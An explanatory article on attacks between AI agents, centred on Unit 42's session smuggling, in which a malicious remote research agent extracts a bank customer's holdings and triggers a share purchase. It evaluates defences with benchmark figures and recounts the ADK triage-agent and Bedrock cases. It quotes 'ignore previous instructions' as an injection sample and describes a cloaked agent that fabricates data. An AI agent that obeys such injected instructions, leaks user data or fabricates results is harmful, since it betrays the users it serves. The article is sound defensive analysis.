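| Context grounding | Probably catches it | May miss questions that stay near the topic | Similar checks on other tasks |
| Signed AgentCards | Help only if the attacker is impersonating another agent | Same | Tests with altered and misleading cards |
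| Visible agent activity | Helps only if someone is watching | Same | None |

*ConVerse* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025) also measured attacks much like Unit 42's. Assistants planned trips, home purchases and insurance with an outside agent that tried, over several turns, to obtain private data or trigger unwanted actions. In travel planning, an assistant running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model Unit 42's victim agent used, leaked the targeted data in 67% of attacks. It did what the attacker wanted in 33% of the attacks aimed at its actions, although many of those attacks only tried to sell the user something extra. The agents talked in a simulation that did not use A2A.

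### Approval through a separate channel

Unit 42 considers out-of-band confirmation the most effective of its measures. When the model tries to use a sensitive tool, the surrounding program pauses and asks the user for approval through a channel that the model can't influence, such as a push notification or a fixed part of the app's screen. The program should write the approval request from the details of the order itself, because a request written by the model could repeat whatever the research assistant had sent it.

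This would very likely have stopped the share purchase, because the program would have paused at buy_stock and asked the customer to approve buying ten shares. A customer who had only asked for news would have had good reason to refuse. *Loopjacking* found that an approval must also apply only to the exact action the person saw.

The leak would still have happened, because it needed no sensitive tool. A stricter rule could require approval for every reply to an outside agent, but the user would then get about eight prompts for one news briefing. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) warn in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* that people who receive too many requests start approving them without reading them, and that an attacker can time a dangerous request for a busy period. Their warning is based on threat modelling, not an experiment on users, but it is plausible.

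A program could instead ask the user only about the replies that matter. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) describes a design in which a separate component beside each agent checks every message and then allows it, removes part of it, blocks it or asks the user. A bank could let "chip makers, past week" through and ask the user before releasing a list of holdings. Such a component can easily recognise an account number but would have more trouble with a sentence like "the customer is worried about two large positions".

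### Checking each message against the task

In context grounding, the client records the user's request as a task anchor. It then compares each of the remote agent's instructions with the anchor and ends the session if one strays too far. Unit 42 doesn't specify how to measure the distance or where to set the limit.

A check that compares the assistant's actions with the original request should catch the share purchase, since a request for market news gives no reason to buy shares. Comparing only topics might miss it, because an order for shares in an AI company uses many of the same words as AI market news.

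The leak is harder for a topic check to catch, because a research assistant that asks which companies the customer holds, so that it can focus the briefing, is still talking about the briefing. In *ConVerse*, questions near the topic, which a topic check would be least likely to catch, were also the most successful. When Claude Sonnet 4 handled insurance tasks, attackers obtained 94% of the data that would have been useful for the task in a less detailed form, 83% of the data that was related but unnecessary, and 58% of the unrelated data.

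*Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) tested a filter that relies on a similar judgement. Before the conversation, a model decided whether each item of the user's data was relevant to the task, and the filter passed relevant items in full and blocked the rest. Attacks on GPT-5 still obtained private data 67.3% of the time. A task anchor would screen incoming messages rather than the user's data, so its error rates could differ.

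Task Shield, which checks whether each instruction and tool call contributes to the user's goal, has much better figures. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports that it had a 2.07% attack success rate and 69.79% utility (roughly, the share of tasks the agent completes) on the AgentDojo benchmark. But AgentDojo tests a single agent in a single turn, with the attack hidden in data that the agent's tools return, so the attacker can't adapt as a remote agent can.

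False alarms matter too, because Unit 42 wants the client to end a suspicious session. If a check wrongly flags a share f of honest messages, and its errors are independent, it will end an honest session of n messages with probability

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

At f = 2%, a session with eight messages from the remote agent would fail about 15% of the time.

*AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new attacks, reports an example of this tradeoff. PIGuard, a filter that looks for injected text, cut the success rate of a fixed set of attacks on the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro from under 10% to zero, but newly generated attacks still succeeded 8.2% of the time. The filter also lowered the model's score on ordinary tasks, with no attack present, from 89.5% to 54.4%.

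The user's wording also matters. In *AutoDojo*'s banking tasks, attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the choice of action to the agent, and 13.9% when the user specified everything. A task anchor would probably also be less effective when the request is open-ended, since "look after my portfolio" rules out very little.

### What a signature proves

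Checking the signature on an AgentCard would stop an attacker who copies a well-known research firm's card, if the client knows which key belongs to the real firm.

*A2ASecBench* shows why a language model shouldn't make that decision just by reading the agent cards. In a selection test separate from their main tests, Li and colleagues had a model pick one card from about ten, all but one of which were altered copies. Some copies replaced a Latin letter with a Cyrillic one that looks the same, and others changed the web address or a version number.

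Five models chose a copied agent card 82% to 83% of the time on average, compared with about 90% for random guessing. In a smaller test with three, five and seven copies, the attack succeeded 76%, 87% and 95% of the time, compared with 75%, 83% and 88% for guessing. The models could barely tell the cards apart, if at all. This is a good argument for signing cards, because a program can check a signature regardless of how a card looks. Li and colleagues recommend verifiable cards but didn't test them.

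A signature check doesn't show how a genuine agent will behave. In capability cloaking, the malicious agent's card is valid and looks harmless, so it would pass the check. Li and colleagues told their cloaked agent to invent everything, inflate all numbers at least a hundredfold and add a banner stating that the data was fabricated. The system didn't detect the agent in any of the three domains, and the system's score on ordinary tasks fell from 0.853 to 0.682 in travel, from 0.872 to 0.595 in healthcare and from 0.962 to 0.749 in finance. Some drop was inevitable with one agent returning made-up data, but the failure to detect it is more worrying because a real attacker wouldn't add a banner.

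Li and colleagues also repeated four of their six attacks with NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a widely used filter, switched on:

| Attack | Success without the filter | Success with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| AgentCard spoofing (altered copies) | 82–83% | Not tested |
| Capability cloaking | 100% | Not tested |
| Flooding a server with half-open tasks | 100% | 85–91% |
| Trapping agents in an endless loop | 100% | 66–73% |
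| Making an agent fetch internal data | 100% | 23–48% |
| Hiding a script in a task's output | 100% | 91–94% |

The filter sat between the user and the application, so it would not have inspected Unit 42's smuggled questions, which passed between the two agents. Companies that buy a filter should check which connections it covers.

### Activity that someone has to read

Finally, Unit 42 suggests showing users what their agent is doing, with live logs, a list of tool calls or a marker on instructions from a remote agent. A customer who saw buy_stock appear during a news search would probably object, but the order might already have gone through. To stop the leak, the customer would have to follow the two agents' conversation as it happened and notice which answer revealed too much.

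Interfaces also tend to hide such details. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a summary like "Analyze data" can conceal a chain of tool calls, and that each agent's expanded view may show only its part of the chain. Logs are more useful after an incident, when an investigator has a reason to read every row. An operator can also have a program monitor the logs and raise an alarm when, for example, a news request leads to a trade.

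### Keeping outside agents away from data and tools

Each of these measures leaves one model with access to the customer's history and the trading tool while it reads messages from an outside agent. A structural remedy is to split the job between two components. The one that talks to the research assistant has no access to the portfolio or buy_stock, and the one that has access to both never reads the research assistant's text.

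The firewalls that Abdelnabi and colleagues built apply this idea to conversations between agents, with controls in both directions:

1. A language model converts each incoming message into a fixed set of fields, such as a hotel's price per night and star rating.
2. An ordinary program checks every field and deletes anything outside the permitted values. It replaces names with labels such as "hotel_3", so a hotel called "ignore previous instructions" has no effect.
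3. A separate firewall makes the user's data less precise before the assistant sees it. A home address becomes "the Paris area". This firewall never reads the outside agent's messages, so the outside agent can't manipulate it.

The researchers ran the 864 attacks from *ConVerse* against the design. For travel planning, they report:

| Assistant's model | Firewalls | Privacy attacks that succeeded | Action attacks that succeeded | Required parts of the plan completed |
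|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Off | 67.2% | 32.6% | 90.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | On | 9.2% | 2.3% | 86.7% |
| GPT-5 | Off | 88.5% | 55.3% | 96.6% |
| GPT-5 | On | 7.8% | 3.3% | 95.6% |

The last column comes from the privacy tests. The quality of GPT-5's plans rose from 8.07 to 8.42 out of 10, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed about the same. Both firewalls were necessary to protect privacy. Attackers still obtained GPT-5's data 20.7% of the time with only the message converter and 29.3% of the time with only the data firewall. The converter accounted for nearly all of the reduction in unwanted actions, lowering the rate to 1.1% by itself.

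These are the best figures for a defence against this kind of attack, but they don't transfer directly to Unit 42's case. Travel offers fit neatly into fields, whereas a news briefing is free text, and Abdelnabi and colleagues acknowledge that their converter works best in domains with a predictable vocabulary. A bank could avoid this problem by showing the briefing directly to the customer without passing it to the model that trades. The firewalls also let through false information in the right format, such as an invented price. The attacks tested came from an existing benchmark, so an attacker who studied the firewalls might succeed more often.

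Tests on ordinary prompt injection support the same approach. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) tested 649 attacks that had all worked on a single agent against a design that divides the tools between isolated agents. Isolation alone reduced the success rate to 0.31% (two attacks), a fixed message format alone reduced it to 14.18%, and the two together reduced it to zero. *Twin Agent* (2026) lets an exploring agent send only short hints to the agent that acts, and found that the maximum hint length controls the trade-off between security and usefulness. The paper offers no formal guarantee that stronger attacks would fail.

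### Agents under one operator

Unit 42 considers the risk lower when one operator controls all the agents. That operator can read every agent's instructions and logs, restrict its tools and switch it off. But two later cases show that a shared operator doesn't make every message between agents safe.

*I'll Just Call You*, a report by the security company Pillar Security (Lisichkin, 2026), describes two AI agents in the code repository for Google's ADK, the toolkit that Unit 42 used for its demonstrations. A triage agent commented on proposed code changes, which anyone could submit. A more powerful agent ran only when a trusted project member posted a comment starting with "@gemini-cli". The triage agent posted from an account with trusted status, so anyone who got it to start a comment with that text could trigger the more powerful agent.

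Lisichkin reproduced the setup in a lab and submitted a change whose description presented the comment as a normal step in the review. The triage agent posted the comment, which started the more powerful agent. That agent could run commands and exposed an access token. An attacker could use the token to edit other people's comments and fake an approving review. Days later, Google added a new pair of agents with a similar flaw, through which an attacker could have reached a long-lived token and a Google Cloud key.

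Google said a person would still have had to merge a malicious change, and judged that the first report didn't merit a payment. It hardened the repository anyway, and by 2 July 2026 it had removed the workflows affected by the second report.

In this case no agent was malicious. An outsider wrote one piece of text in advance that tricked the triage agent into posting a comment, and that comment started a second agent because the triage agent's account was trusted. The attack didn't use A2A or a conversation over several turns. Signing the comment would not have helped, since it did come from the triage agent's account. To prevent the attack, Google's operators needed to require a trigger that the triage agent could not produce and to remove the trusted status of its account.

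The other case is Unit 42's *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents*, which tests the multi-agent feature in Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for building AI applications. The researchers used a sample energy-management application in which a supervisor agent delegates to three specialist agents. Posing as an ordinary chatbot user, they worked out how the application routed requests and what the specialists did, then sent instructions to the one they wanted. They obtained descriptions of that agent's instructions and tools, and had a specialist open a fraudulent ticket requesting a refund.

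In Unit 42's Bedrock tests, the user was the attacker rather than the victim, and the instructions went from the supervisor to the specialists, the opposite direction from session smuggling. The tests ran with Bedrock's built-in protections off. When Unit 42 turned on Bedrock's filter for prompt attacks, the filter blocked every attack. It might do less well against a remote agent's polite question about a customer's holdings, which doesn't look like an attack.

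These cases suggest that a company running all its own agents should limit each agent according to what it reads. An agent that reads public text or customer messages should have few tools, its own limited account and no way to start a more powerful agent on its own.

### Agents from different organisations

A bank can't inspect a research company's agent, so it has to assume that the agent may become malicious. The most useful change is to remove what a hostile agent could exploit. The component that requests news should receive the search terms and nothing about the customer, and the program should disable buy_stock during a news request, regardless of the model's output. Trades should require confirmation through a separate channel that shows the company, number of shares and price.

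The bank can then limit its assistant to a short list of partners and verify their signed cards. A contract with each partner also gives the bank some recourse if a genuine agent misbehaves. Context checks and logs are also worth adding, but the *ConVerse* results are a reason not to rely on a model to judge which questions are safe. A limit on the number of turns is not enough either, because attacks in that benchmark typically appeared by the second or third turn.

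This separation is somewhat less convenient. A research assistant that has no information about the customer will write a more general briefing, and the bank's own software will have to pick out the parts that are relevant to the portfolio.

### Has anyone used session smuggling in a real attack?

No confirmed case appears to have become public by early December 2026. In August, Lisichkin described the ADK finding as the first practical case of one agent exploiting another in a production system, which suggests that Pillar Security knew of no earlier one. But Lisichkin ran the full attack only in a lab, although other people had already been trying to inject instructions into the live triage agent.

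However, agents have manipulated one another in public. Abdelnabi and colleagues cite reports from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where agents received instructions to delete their own accounts, override their system prompts and reveal the secret keys they use to log in to other services. Those attacks spread through the network and did not involve a client that had delegated a task.

In *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, a Unit 42 report from November, Dekel and Fakterman (2026) tracked campaigns in which attackers' autonomous agents used standard tools to automate break-ins across several platforms. An attacker who can do that could presumably also run a malicious research assistant, and a resulting leak like the one in Unit 42's demonstration could easily go unreported.
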